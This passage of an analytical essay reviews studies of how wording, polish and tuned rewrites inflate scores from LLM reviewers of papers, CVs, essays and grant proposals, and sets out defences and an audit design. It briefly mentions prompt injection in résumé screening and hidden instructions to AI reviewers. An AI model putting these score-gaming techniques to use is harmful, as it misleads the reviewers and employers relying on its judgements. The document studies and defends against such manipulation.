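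Mechanical replacement probably also made the text clumsy, so Oppenheimer reversed the change in a later experiment, replacing the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. The 85 students rated the simpler version's author as more intelligent, at 4.80 out of 7 against 4.26, which clumsiness can't explain.

Oppenheimer's statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper reports a significant difference between the three versions in the first experiment, but the printed test statistic gives p ≈ 0.09. The correlation between complexity and rating, a better test of a steady trend, gives p ≈ 0.04, and the dissertation abstract result has a p-value of almost exactly 0.05. The effect is probably real, since the experiments agree on its direction, but it could be much smaller than estimated.

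Oppenheimer attributes the effect mainly to difficulty of reading, since the same text also made its author seem less intelligent when it was set in a hard-to-read font. When the cause of the difficulty was obvious and irrelevant, readers overcorrected. An LLM may not respond to difficulty in the same way, and changes in vocabulary barely affected the AI reviewers in Ming Li's experiment. People could well be easier to sway through vocabulary than LLMs are.

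In another experiment, Oppenheimer gave 39 students one of two translations of a paragraph by Descartes and told only half of them who had written it. Naming Descartes raised the author's rated intelligence by about 1.7 points out of 7, while using the simpler translation raised it by 0.8. This is a poor test of prestige bias, because knowing that Descartes wrote the paragraph is a good reason to think its author intelligent.

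Research evaluation provides more relevant evidence. Eriksson cites Peters and Ceci (1982) and two later studies as showing that the prestige of authors and their institutions influences judgements of quality. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues describe an experiment in which scholars in certain fields rated otherwise identical abstracts higher when the author seemed to be a man.

### People and LLMs on the same texts

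The claim that AI reviewers of scientific papers are easier to sway than human reviewers is unproven. Testing it would require giving both groups the same pairs of papers. The experiments on rewriting papers for AI reviewers don't appear to have asked experts to score both versions, and the human experiments above didn't include LLMs.

Direct comparisons on confident wording and on markdown both suggest that people are harder to sway than LLM judges when judging chatbot answers. But comparing two short answers is much easier than reviewing a paper, and a tired reviewer with a long paper may rely more on its surface.

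### How human editors treated AI-written papers

AI prose doesn't seem to have impressed human editors at *Organization Science*, a management journal. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used Pangram's detector to score how heavily each submitted abstract relied on AI writing. The table covers submissions since ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
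|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The last figure is probably a little too low. About a third of the papers sent to reviewers in that row have no outcome in the data, presumably because a decision was still pending. If they do as well as the others, the journal will invite about 4.7% of the group to revise, which is still far below the rate for papers with little AI writing.

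Abstracts with more AI writing contained fewer hedges and more specific details such as numbers, which would probably have helped them with an AI reviewer. They also used more jargon and were harder to read, but poor readability doesn't explain the rejections. After adjustment for readability, date, editor and whether all the authors worked in countries where English isn't the native language, fully AI-written abstracts were still rejected without review about 19 percentage points more often than fully human ones.

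Authors with weaker papers may rely more on AI, so these data don't show that the editors weren't swayed by polish. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI writing and rejection was no longer significant. This is consistent with the editors responding to weaker papers rather than to AI prose, but the comparison also uses less data, which could explain the loss of significance.

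Readability still predicted the editors' decisions among papers by the same author. The editors may have responded to presentation by favouring plain prose, or authors may write more clearly when they have better results. An editor who recognised AI prose and rejected a paper for it would also be judging by the surface, but Gartenberg and colleagues think editors were unlikely to do this during the period they studied.

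After similar adjustments, the rate of rejection without review was 32 points higher for teams based entirely in countries where English isn't the native language than for other teams. AI writing did not narrow this gap, which suggests that AI polish gave these authors little help with human editors. The gap isn't a measure of language bias, because topic, theory and methods could all contribute to it.

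### Shared errors and scattered errors

Even if people were equally easy to sway, AI reviewers could do more harm by all making the same mistake. Suppose a rewrite changes three people's ratings by +1.0, −0.6 and +0.2. The average rises by only 0.2, and the author couldn't have known in advance who would like the new version. If the rewrite adds 0.5 points with one AI model, the average rises by 0.5 however many copies of that model review it. The author can also test the rewrite on the model before submitting.

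The same point holds for errors in general. If each rating has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers correlate at ρ, the average of n ratings has an error variance of

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, three reviewers reduce the typical error from 1 point to 0.63. With ρ = 0.5 they reduce it only to 0.82, and no number of reviewers can bring it below 0.71.

Shared errors can also affect a paper at more than one venue. If three venues each have an independent 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good paper, the chance that all three reject it is 2.7%. If all three use the same model, and the model always gives that paper the same verdict, the chance is 30%.

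Baumann and colleagues warn of a "hivemind" in which AI reviewers agree too much. In their study, AI scores correlated much more closely with each other than with human scores. This doesn't prove that the AI reviewers share errors, because accurate reviewers would also agree with each other, and noise in the human scores lowers their correlation with the AI scores. The text of AI reviews of the same paper was also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.88 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. One stock phrase appeared in the GPT reviews of 13.3% of papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. However, reviewers who use similar language don't necessarily make similar mistakes.

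The transfer experiments are better evidence. In Yang and colleagues' study, about 60% of the gain carried over to a different model. Lin Li and colleagues regard their transfer results as roughly a lower bound, since they never optimised an abstract for several reviewers at once. Models don't share every bias, though. Assertive wording helped with GPT-5 mini but not with Claude Sonnet 5. The argument about shared errors is therefore strongest when many venues use the same model.

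One reply is that people share biases too. If human tastes simply cancelled out, Eriksson and Oppenheimer would have found no average effect. Authors have also long used writing guides and advice from colleagues to exploit human tastes. But they can't submit 20 versions of an abstract to the same human reviewers and keep the one that scores best.

Another reply is that human decisions are very noisy. Baumann and colleagues cite the NeurIPS 2021 consistency experiment, which found that a paper's outcome depends a lot on which reviewers it gets. Noise can cause larger errors than a modest bias. If three people's ratings have independent errors of 1 point and no bias, their average has a typical error of 0.58 points. An AI reviewer that overrates a rewritten paper by 0.45 points, with other errors of 0.2, has a slightly smaller typical error of √(0.45² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.49 points.

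I think this reply rebuts the idea that human review is accurate, but it doesn't answer the worry about gaming. The figure of 0.2 also makes the AI look better than it is, because averaging doesn't remove its consistent misjudgements of particular papers. Bad luck with human reviewers can happen to anyone, but the gain from rewriting goes only to authors who are willing to do it.

### Do people follow an inflated AI review?

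Where people make the final decision, an inflated AI review matters only if it changes that decision. Lin Li and colleagues write that such reviews could bias area chairs and turn some rejections into acceptances. In the main text, they infer this from the higher AI scores and report no experiment in which area chairs saw reviews of the original and rewritten papers. They also suggest that more consistent ratings would seem more trustworthy, which is plausible but also an inference.

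They also cite *The AI Review Lottery* by Russo and colleagues (2025). According to its subtitle, AI-assisted reviews boost papers' scores and acceptance rates. That is closer to evidence about real decisions, but it concerns AI assistance in general, not reviews inflated by rewriting. AI-assisted reviews could also raise acceptance rates without persuading anyone, because each comes with a rating that counts toward the paper's average. For example, a paper with human ratings of 5, 5 and 6 and an AI-generated rating of 4 averages 5.0. If rewriting raises the AI rating by 1.3 points, the average rises to about 5.3, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

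Other evidence on whether people follow AI reviews is mixed. Baumann and colleagues cite a study at ICLR 2025 in which 27% of reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews updated them. But improving a review is different from changing a decision about a paper. In the AAAI survey, only a small minority of committee members said that an AI review had changed their evaluation.

At *Organization Science*, papers whose reviews contained more AI writing were about as likely to be rejected as others. Gartenberg and colleagues suspect that the editors ignored these reviews or relied on the human ones. But the estimate is imprecise, and is compatible with fully AI-written reviews lowering the rejection rate by 8 percentage points or raising it by 16. It also covers all AI-written reviews, not only those that were too generous.

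Researchers could test this directly by giving area chairs the same paper and human reviews, randomly adding an AI review of either the original or the rewritten version, and comparing the chairs' recommendations. A second experiment could vary whether the AI review includes a rating, to separate the rating's influence from that of the comments.

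## Are job applications, essays and funding proposals judged by their surface too?

LLMs that screen job applications are influenced by wording too, but the largest effects come from experiments in which the model was given only a small part of the application. For essays and funding proposals, the evidence is too limited to estimate the size of the effect.

### CV summaries written by the screener

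In hiring, substance means a candidate's qualifications, experience and skills. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 CVs that job seekers had written before LLMs were common, each with a short summary of the candidate. An LLM wrote a new summary from the rest of the CV. Then, given only the two summaries, it chose the stronger one.

The five larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, strongly preferred their own summaries. Their self-preference was 67 to 82% after the study adjusted for features such as length and tone. This measure is the difference between how often a model picks its own summary and how often it picks the alternative, so a model with a self-preference of 82% picks its own summary 91% of the time and the alternative 9% of the time.

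Some of this preference may be deserved. A quarter of the human-written summaries had 32 words or fewer, and the shortest had three. The LLMs had to write between 32 and 84 words and could draw on the whole CV, so their summaries may have contained more information. The preference weakened but persisted when the LLMs only reworded the existing summaries. The models also kept choosing their own summaries when human readers preferred the original, although there were at most 90 human judgements per model.

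The apparent self-preference may also be a preference for LLM prose in general. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more often than the reverse. The study never had a model choose between a human summary and one by a different LLM, so its results can't show which preference is at work. If the preference is general, applicants don't need to guess which model an employer uses.

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Five candidates each entered twice, once with the human summary and once with the screener's own, and competed for four interviews. The versions with the screener's summary were 23 to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. If the 60% is a relative increase, they got about 2.5 of the four places, compared with two in an even split. But the paper also uses "more likely" for gaps in percentage points, and a 60-point gap would mean 3.5 places. Either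 way, the simulation probably exaggerates the effect on real shortlists, because each candidate competed against an equally qualified copy, while real applicants also differ in qualifications.

### Cover letters with the CV attached

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested how adding a candidate's CV affects the scores models give to cover letters. Eleven models wrote letters for the same candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs, and nine models scored the letters on a ten-point scale, with and without the CV.

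When the screeners saw only the letter, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, scoring 0.45 points above the average letter for the same candidate, while those by Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 points below it. When the screeners also had the CV, the largest advantage for any writer fell to 0.12 points. By comparison, when they saw only the CVs, the better-matched half of the candidates outscored the other half by 2.25 points.

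This suggests that the large preferences in the CV study depended partly on hiding the rest of the CV. This isn't proof, because LLMs wrote all of the letters, and the gap between human and LLM writing may be larger and more persistent than the gaps between LLMs.

Even when everyone used the same model, about two of the 25 stronger candidates fell out of the top half. In the worst pairing, all the stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B and all the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. That mismatch pushed out about 1.8 more, roughly doubling the error rate.

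Each model chose which facts to mention, so these letters differ in content as well as presentation. Similarity to the job advertisement was the feature most closely tied to a high score. The similarity measure doesn't distinguish letters that deserve credit for explaining how the candidate meets the requirements from letters that merely repeat the advertisement's words.

### The same qualifications in different words

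In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) kept qualifications fixed more strictly. They invented 102 candidates in 17 occupations and changed each CV in four ways: padding, paragraphs instead of bullet points, LLM polish, and the kind of garbled layout that file conversion can produce. Six small open models scored each CV separately. Making the same kind of change to both CVs in a pair altered how their scores compared in 28.5 to 45.6% of cases.

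That sounds worse than it is, because a move from a tie to a preference counts as a change. The study also doesn't report how often the result changes when a model scores the same text twice. With one model, Qwen2.5-7B, garbled layout changed the most results (47%), followed by LLM polish (40%). An applicant may not know that their file's layout has been garbled. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, notes that LLMs still have difficulty extracting information from CVs with varied layouts.

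Stronger models do better at screening CVs. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, created pairs of CVs in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications plus one to three more. They also created equally qualified pairs that differed in wording and in signs of race or gender, where the right answer was to decline to choose. The ranges below cover CVs generated by two LLMs, and the last column covers software engineering jobs only.

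| Screener | Chose the better CV, one extra qualification | Chose the better CV, three extra | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |

Llama 3.3 70B seems immune to wording mostly because it often didn't choose between candidates, even when one was better. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 detected real differences and were usually unaffected by irrelevant ones. They might do less well if an employer required them to rank everyone. On average, the models were also about nine percentage points less accurate on real CVs than on generated ones.

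### Missing qualifications and added claims

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, used a similar method with four recent open-weight models and 14 jobs. All four models reliably detected preferred qualifications added to a CV. When the researchers removed three required qualifications, detection ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In one example, removing three required qualifications from a CV for a software job lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model still recommended the candidate every time.

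This asymmetry favours applicants who claim a lot. An added qualification in these experiments is only added text, and a screener that reads only the CV cannot check whether it is true. The same limit applies to AI reviewers reading papers with invented results. Neither study tested whether a model gives less credit to a skill that the CV lists without supporting experience.

All four models also tended to favour the second of two CVs, so position bias persists in at least some recent models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first.

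Crude tricks don't seem to work well. In a student project described by Gies College of Business (2026), stuffing a CV with keywords lowered its LLM score, while changes in language and prestige markers had no significant effect. Subtler self-promotion can help when few applicants use it, but *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the advantage collapsed once the practice became widespread.

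Confident wording matters in interviews, as it does in papers. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gave seven LLMs confident and hedged answers with equivalent content. The LLMs were more likely to reject candidates who hedged, or to advance them only with reservations. The study had no neutral version of each answer, so the difference could be mostly a penalty for hedging rather than a reward for confidence.

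### When a good letter stops being informative

Rewarding a polished application made some sense when writing one took effort and skill. Human employers seem to have noticed that AI writing tools changed this. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that after a freelancing platform introduced such a tool, employers relied less on cover letters and more on past work. The study found no effect on overall matching rates or wages.

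According to Pagan and colleagues, *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) estimated that the loss of this signal on Freelancer.com caused high-ability workers to be hired 19% less often. An LLM screener that still rewards polish would therefore be relying on what is now a much weaker sign of ability.

### Essays

The writing in an essay is often part of its substance. A wide vocabulary deserves credit in a language exam but not in a history exam, so whether an LLM's sensitivity to vocabulary is a fault can depend on the exam.

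Older scoring software was easy to fool. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built BABEL, a program that turned a few keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. Commercial scoring software gave some of these essays high marks. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) cites later studies in which off-topic passages and stock phrases such as "on the other hand" had an outsized effect on automated scores.

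It remains unclear how much length, vocabulary or false content affects the marks that current LLMs give to full essays. The newest LLM judges of short answers don't reward padding and usually catch gibberish, so a BABEL essay would probably fail today. A fluent essay built on false claims is harder to catch, because the marker has to know that the claims are false.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested 20 essays that GPT-4.1 wrote for an Estonian exam with guidance based on the marking rubric. Nineteen got the maximum of 27 points and one got 26, while 764 student essays averaged 13.95. This shows how easily an LLM can meet a rubric's criteria, but it isn't evidence that the marking favoured surface over substance, because the essays may simply have been good.

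### Funding proposals

A funding proposal has no results yet, so its substance is the importance of the question and the quality of the plan. Experts often disagree about both. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers' scores for 4,000 social science proposals.

The clearest example of LLM triage comes from La Caixa, a Spanish foundation. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), an LLM scores the proposals, and two human experts quickly review those with the lowest scores. La Caixa rejects a proposal at this stage only if it scored low and both experts consider it weak. Every other proposal gets three detailed expert reviews.

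This procedure limits how much plain prose can hurt a good proposal, which misses out on a full review only if the LLM and both experts misjudge it. That is more likely if the experts defer to the LLM or if all three mark the proposal down for awkward writing. A weak but polished proposal could skip the quick review, but it would still have to convince three experts, so the main harm would be the time they spend on it.

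There appears to be no public, independent audit of how wording affects this triage. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, searched 221,425 funded abstracts from American and British agencies for typical LLM wording. Such a search can show how far the wording has spread, but testing whether it helps a proposal get funded requires a comparison with rejected proposals.

### Research ideas before and after the work

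An experiment by Si and colleagues, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), shows how unreliable promise can be. It randomly assigned ideas from human experts or an LLM to 43 researchers, who carried them out. Human experts, not LLMs, rated the ideas beforehand and the finished projects afterwards, without knowing where the ideas came from. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the changes in the average ratings, which use a ten-point scale:

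| Criterion | LLM ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the work was done, experts expected the LLM ideas to be more effective, rating them 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the LLM ideas scored lower, at 4.13 against 4.78, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

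The experts had overrated the LLM ideas, though not necessarily because of polished wording. Some problems with an idea appear only when someone tries it. The selection process may also have contributed. The system generated 4,000 initial ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament, so the winners were the ones that looked best on paper. The experts would tend to overrate those winners if they were impressed by the same features that had earned a high rank. A funder that selects proposals by AI score and then asks people to confirm the choice could have the same problem.

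### Testing scores against outcomes

Employers can eventually see how well the people they hired perform, and funders can see what the projects they funded produced. Examiners rarely have such a clear outcome to check against. An employer could have an LLM score past applications twice, once as submitted and once after a rewrite that changes only the presentation, then use its performance records to test which scores predict performance better.

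Rewriting would make the predictions worse only if the gains varied between applicants. Let σ be the standard deviation of the original scores and r their correlation with performance. If the gains have a standard deviation of τ and are unrelated to both performance and the original scores, the new correlation is

rσ / √(σ² + τ²).

With r = 0.30, σ = 1 and τ = 0.45, the correlation drops to 0.27. An employer would need records for roughly 2,000 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that small, so only large organisations could realistically run this test.

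Another difficulty is that the records cover only people who were hired. *Decision Traces* (2026) compared the keywords that conventional recruitment software found in CVs with later sales at an insurance company. Agents with more keywords sold slightly less (r = −0.09), and the paper suggests CV padding as one reason. But selection could produce the same pattern. If the company hired some people for their keywords and others for a strong interview, those with few keywords would mostly have interviewed well and might sell more for that reason.

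Letting a few low-scoring applicants through at random would get around this. An employer could interview and hire some of them on the usual terms, and a funder could send a random sample of the proposals it would otherwise reject to full review. Without such a sample, neither would find out how many good applicants it had screened out.

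## What makes a screening system harder to sway?

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions, but the results so far are disappointing. Ming Li and colleagues found that strict instructions lowered ratings but did not consistently make them less sensitive to wording. Rewriting sometimes had a larger effect under strict instructions. When Opus 4.8 strengthened all six features at once, the share of papers rated 6 or higher rose by 11.2 percentage points under strict instructions and by 6.5 under standard ones.

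More detailed instructions don't seem to solve the problem either. Lin Li and colleagues tuned abstracts to moderately detailed instructions, and those abstracts still raised some ratings when the instructions were more detailed.

An instruction that names the bias might work better, such as telling the model not to lower a soundness score because of hedges. In a control test by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, four of the six LLM reviewers clearly changed their scores when told to weigh linguistic style. Models that can follow an instruction to reward style may also be able to follow one to ignore it, but ignoring it is probably harder.

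### Separate scores, or separate reading

Asking for separate scores and sorting papers by soundness instead of overall rating would not remove the effect of wording, because wording affects the soundness and contribution scores as well as presentation. In Ming Li and colleagues' study, changes in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's overall rating under strict instructions correlated at about 0.8 with changes in its contribution score, 0.6 with soundness and less than 0.2 with presentation. The pattern differed between models, so no single criterion is safe for all of them.

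Yang and colleagues propose a stricter separation, which they haven't tested. The model would score soundness first, using only the methods, experiments and results, and judge the writing afterwards.

A screening model can't be swayed by a rewritten abstract if it never sees the abstract. Leaving out the introduction, related work and discussion as well would remove much of the text that Yang and colleagues' rewriter relied on. In the first successful round for each paper, the rewriter had strengthened the list of contributions in 87.2% of cases, expanded the discussion in 66.0% and repositioned the related work in 44.7%.

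Some persuasion would still get through. In one example, the rewriter restated a known relationship as a formal proposition without adding new mathematics. The AI reviewer had complained that the theory was "not rigorously established", but after the rewrite it complained only that the theory lacked deeper analysis. A proposition like this could easily go in the methods section. Authors can also emphasise favourable comparisons in captions and results, and evidence framing had the largest effect of the six features that Ming Li and colleagues tested.

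The main drawback of omitting sections such as the introduction is that a reviewer may not know which question the experiments answer or what is new about them. People would then have to judge novelty and significance, which AI reviewers are weak at anyway. An organiser could test this remedy fairly easily by scoring matched versions of submissions with and without those sections.

### Checking each claim against the evidence

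A more ambitious approach is to have the model list a paper's claims, quote the result behind each one, and decide whether it is strong enough to support the claim. In principle, this would reverse the incentive to write boldly, because a bigger claim would need more evidence.

A review system could build a map that ties each claim and piece of evidence to an exact quotation, as Teo and colleagues did to plant contradictions. Their own review system instead takes notes on the evidence and possible gaps before writing a review. It costs about $0.50 per paper, and a version with one prompt instead of three performed about as well for a third of the price.

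A little indirect evidence suggests that a system like this might be harder to sway. It commented more on validity and less on clarity than human reviewers did. But a review can discuss validity at length and still accept the paper's description of itself. Teo and colleagues tested their system against inserted instructions, not against ordinary rewording.

Claim checking also fails if the model misjudges the evidence, and the system found far fewer real errors than planted ones. Error-detection tools also raise false alarms. Baumann and colleagues cite false positive rates as high as 35% for current tools, but they don't specify whether that means 35% of the reported errors or 35% of the sound papers, which would make a big difference to the workload.

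### One neutral style for everyone

An LLM could rewrite every submission in the same neutral style before the AI reviewer sees it. A full rewrite cost Baumann and colleagues $0.25 per paper. At that rate, a conference with 29,000 submissions would spend about $7,250.

*ECHO* (2026) provides indirect evidence from a different problem, matching anonymous peer reviews to submissions by their style and content. When an LLM paraphrased the reviews into neutral academic English, the information from style fell from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, where one bit halves a list of equally likely candidates. The information from content fell only from 1.12 to 1.09 bits. The correct submission was still in the top ten 49.7% of the time, compared with 63.4% before paraphrasing and 5.3% by chance.

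Rewriting can remove much of a text's style while keeping most of its content. But the stylistic features that identify a writer may not be the ones that sway a reviewer, and LLM rewriters add features of their own. Baumann and colleagues' rewrites contained more hedges and more emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust", than the originals.

Claims are harder to rewrite because the rewriter has to choose between "reduces errors" and "may reduce errors", and the wrong choice changes the paper's substance. Rewriting could also leave the framing intact, since a paper can call its two datasets complementary even in plain prose.

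### Filters for manipulated papers

Filters that look for manipulation are unlikely to stop ordinary wording from swaying a screening system. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (Zhao, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that splits a submission into passages and figures and compares each with a database of known attacks. The paper reports no false positives. The filter could catch a visible figure that contains instructions to the AI reviewer, but a reworded abstract contains no such instructions.

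The team also tested perplexity detection, which flags text that is hard for a language model to predict. This method probably wouldn't catch Lin Li and colleagues' abstracts, which were at most slightly less predictable than the originals.

Yang and colleagues argue that even with a perfect detector, it would be unclear what to flag. A new related-work section may place a paper fairly among earlier work or overstate its novelty, and telling which requires knowledge of the science.

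### Comparing papers in pairs

If a model compares submissions in pairs, it no longer matters that it would give nearly every paper a 7. But the comparison doesn't remove a preference for bold wording. Let θ be a paper's merit, s its boldness and β the model's taste for boldness, and suppose that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[θ_A − θ_B + β(s_A − s_B)])).

If both papers are equally bold, the last term disappears. If A and B are equally good but A is one unit bolder, A wins 62% of the time when β = 0.5. More comparisons would measure that advantage more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

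Pairwise comparison also takes more computation. Comparing every pair among 1,000 papers takes 499,500 comparisons. Giving each paper ten opponents reduces that to 5,000, but the model still reads ten times as much text as it would if it scored each paper once.

Letting the model declare a tie may help. In Castleman and colleagues' hiring experiment, GPT-5 nearly always declined to choose between equally qualified candidates. A conference could have people review the papers that tie often, although research papers are much harder to match on merit than invented CVs.

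### A panel or a better model?

A panel of different models offers some protection against authors who tune a paper to one of them. In Yang and colleagues' transfer test, a paper tuned to one model would have gained about 1.06 points on average from a panel of all three, compared with 1.42 from that model alone. An author who tuned the paper to the whole panel would probably gain more.

A panel does less to reduce biases that its members share. Ming Li and colleagues found that AI reviewers agreed more about the ranking of papers than about which papers benefited from rewriting. Averaging their scores should therefore cancel some of the gains specific to one model, but not the general preference for assertive claims. Under standard instructions, the gap between assertive and cautious versions averaged 0.47 points across five reviewers, but was 0.16 for GPT-5.5. Using GPT-5.5 alone would have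 limited this bias more than using the panel, with fewer reviews.

### Training on matched versions

An organiser who can train a model could teach it to give matched versions the same score. Let f be the model's score, x a paper, x′ a presentation-only rewrite and x⁻ a version with a planted flaw. Training would then minimise the average of

[f(x) − f(x′)]² + max(0, m − [f(x) − f(x⁻)]).

The first term penalises any difference in score between the matched versions. The second penalises the model unless the flawed version scores at least m points lower, so the model can't avoid a penalty by giving every paper the same score.

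*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that training on targeted examples reduced similar biases in reward models. This is encouraging, but those models score chatbot answers, not research papers. A model trained this way might also learn to ignore only the kinds of rewriting in its training data.

Good matched versions are also hard to produce. Only 20 of the 30 pairs in Yang and colleagues' human check counted as preserved, and training on pairs like the other 10 could teach a model to overlook real changes. Ming Li and colleagues spent $29,166 on rewrites and reviews of 120 papers, although most of the reviews wouldn't be needed for training.

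### Giving the model less to decide

Organisers can also limit the harm by restricting what the model does. Baumann and colleagues think AI may be suitable for tasks whose output people can verify quickly, such as finding formatting errors or invented references. Confident wording doesn't change whether a reference exists. Other checks that seem simple are less secure. Baumann and colleagues cite a 2024 NeurIPS trial in which an LLM assistant for the conference's checklist was helpful but could be gamed.

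A conference can let the model comment but not score, as AAAI did. This prevents automatic ranking, but rewriting a paper also affects the comments. Yang and colleagues found that it was easier to gain praise than to soften criticism, so it would be sensible to pass on only the criticisms, each with a page reference that a person can check. A polished paper could still avoid some criticisms, but it wouldn't come with a list of inflated strengths.

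The model could also comment on human reviews instead of papers, which should give a paper's wording less direct influence on the AI's output. ICLR tried this in 2025 in a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews. However, Baumann and colleagues warn that people may defer to AI suggestions of any kind.

If the model does rank papers, people should read a random sample of those it places below the cutoff. Suppose it places 841 of 1,000 papers there, and people read 100 of them and find four that deserved to pass. The best estimate is that the model wrongly stopped about 34 papers, but the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 80. Even if people find none in the sample, the model could have wrongly stopped as many as 25.

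The organiser should mix the low-ranked papers with papers that passed, so that readers don't know which are which. Such a sample measures wrongful rejections but corrects few of them, since only four of the roughly 34 papers would get a second chance. La Caixa's procedure offers more protection because experts look at every low-scoring proposal, but it takes more of their time.

### What organisers should have to show

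Baumann and colleagues set three requirements for using AI in peer review at scale:

- Organisers should test the system against manipulation, including simple LLM rewrites, before they use it. A system that is trivial to game shouldn't influence acceptance.
- They should validate its accuracy and show that its false positive rate is acceptable.
- They should publish the prompts, the model versions and how the system fits into the review process.

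Meeting these requirements wouldn't settle who is accountable for a bad decision or whether researchers want AI reviews. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers didn't support official AI reviews.

One objection to the third requirement is that authors could test drafts on an exact copy of the reviewer. Yang and colleagues' transfer experiments suggest that keeping the instructions secret would offer little protection, because the gains largely carried over to other conferences' guidelines. Keeping the model secret would help more, since less of the gain carried over to other models.

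A reasonable compromise would be to publish the prompts and a shortlist of tested models before the deadline, then draw one model at random for the whole conference. The organiser could reveal the exact version when the decisions are released and give an independent auditor access earlier. Authors could still tune their papers to the whole shortlist, but that would be harder than tuning them to one known model.

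### An audit that an organiser could run

The following audit is for a system that gives an overall rating from 1 to 10. The organiser draws 200 submissions at random from the previous year, with the authors' permission, and leaves out any that the model may have seen in training. The pass criteria use 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Papers | Fresh reviews per version | The system passes if |
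|---|---|---|---|
| Bold version minus cautious version | 200 | 4 | The upper end of the interval is below 0.25 |
| Harmless edit minus planted flaw | 200 | 4 | The lower end of the interval is above 1 |
| Version tuned to the system minus original | 50 | 4 | The upper end of the interval is below 0.5 |

An LLM writes both the bold and the cautious versions. The number of hedges should stay within the range found in real submissions. Before any scoring, two experts compare the versions without knowing which is which, and the organiser replaces pairs whose substance differs. The organiser should also include some identical pairs to check the experts' reliability.

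Each planted flaw should contradict a main claim. Teo and colleagues first tried altering random sentences, but this sometimes changed a claim in the abstract and sometimes a minor detail. The harmless edit should change the same passage by about the same amount without affecting its meaning.

For the third comparison, an outside team can use up to 27 reviews per paper to tune its version, which is also the maximum in Yang and colleagues' eight-round procedure. The final comparison uses new reviews.

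The organiser must write down the criteria and exclusions before seeing any scores, and also needs a rule for missing reviews. Ming Li and colleagues report that some of their reviews failed to produce valid records, apparently in part because a paper's topic triggered the model's safeguards. Counting these failures separately would show whether the system can handle all the submissions it is supposed to screen.

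The margin of error for the first comparison would be about 0.08 points if the wording effect across papers and repeated ratings of the same paper each had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With a reviewer as noisy as Gemini 3.5 Flash, it would be about 0.14 points.

The limit of 0.25 is a judgement about how much unfairness to accept. In the earlier triage example, where about 16% of papers pass, if half the authors gained 0.25, 19% of them would pass, compared with 13% of the others. GPT-5.5's gap of 0.16 between assertive and cautious versions would barely meet the criterion, while the other four reviewers, with gaps of 0.37 to 0.71, would fail.

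GPT-5.5 had a larger gap for evidence framing, at 0.28, so it would fail if the versions also differed in how much they emphasised their results. The organiser therefore has to decide beforehand whether that emphasis deserves credit.

The other two limits are based on the gap of about one point between accepted and rejected papers in Yang and colleagues' calibration test. A flaw in a main claim should lower a paper's score by at least that much, and tuning should raise it by less than half that much. All three of their AI reviewers would exceed the tuning limit, with mean gains of 0.91 to 1.47 points.

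The audit needs up to 4,950 AI reviews, which would cost roughly $2,500 to $5,000 at $0.50 to $1 each. Checking the content is the larger expense, at about 167 hours if two experts each spend 20 minutes per pair on 250 pairs, not counting any replacements.

The organiser should repeat the audit whenever the model or its instructions change, because either change can alter how much wording affects the score. A system that passes only the planted-flaw test may still help point out possible errors, but its score shouldn't decide which papers people read.
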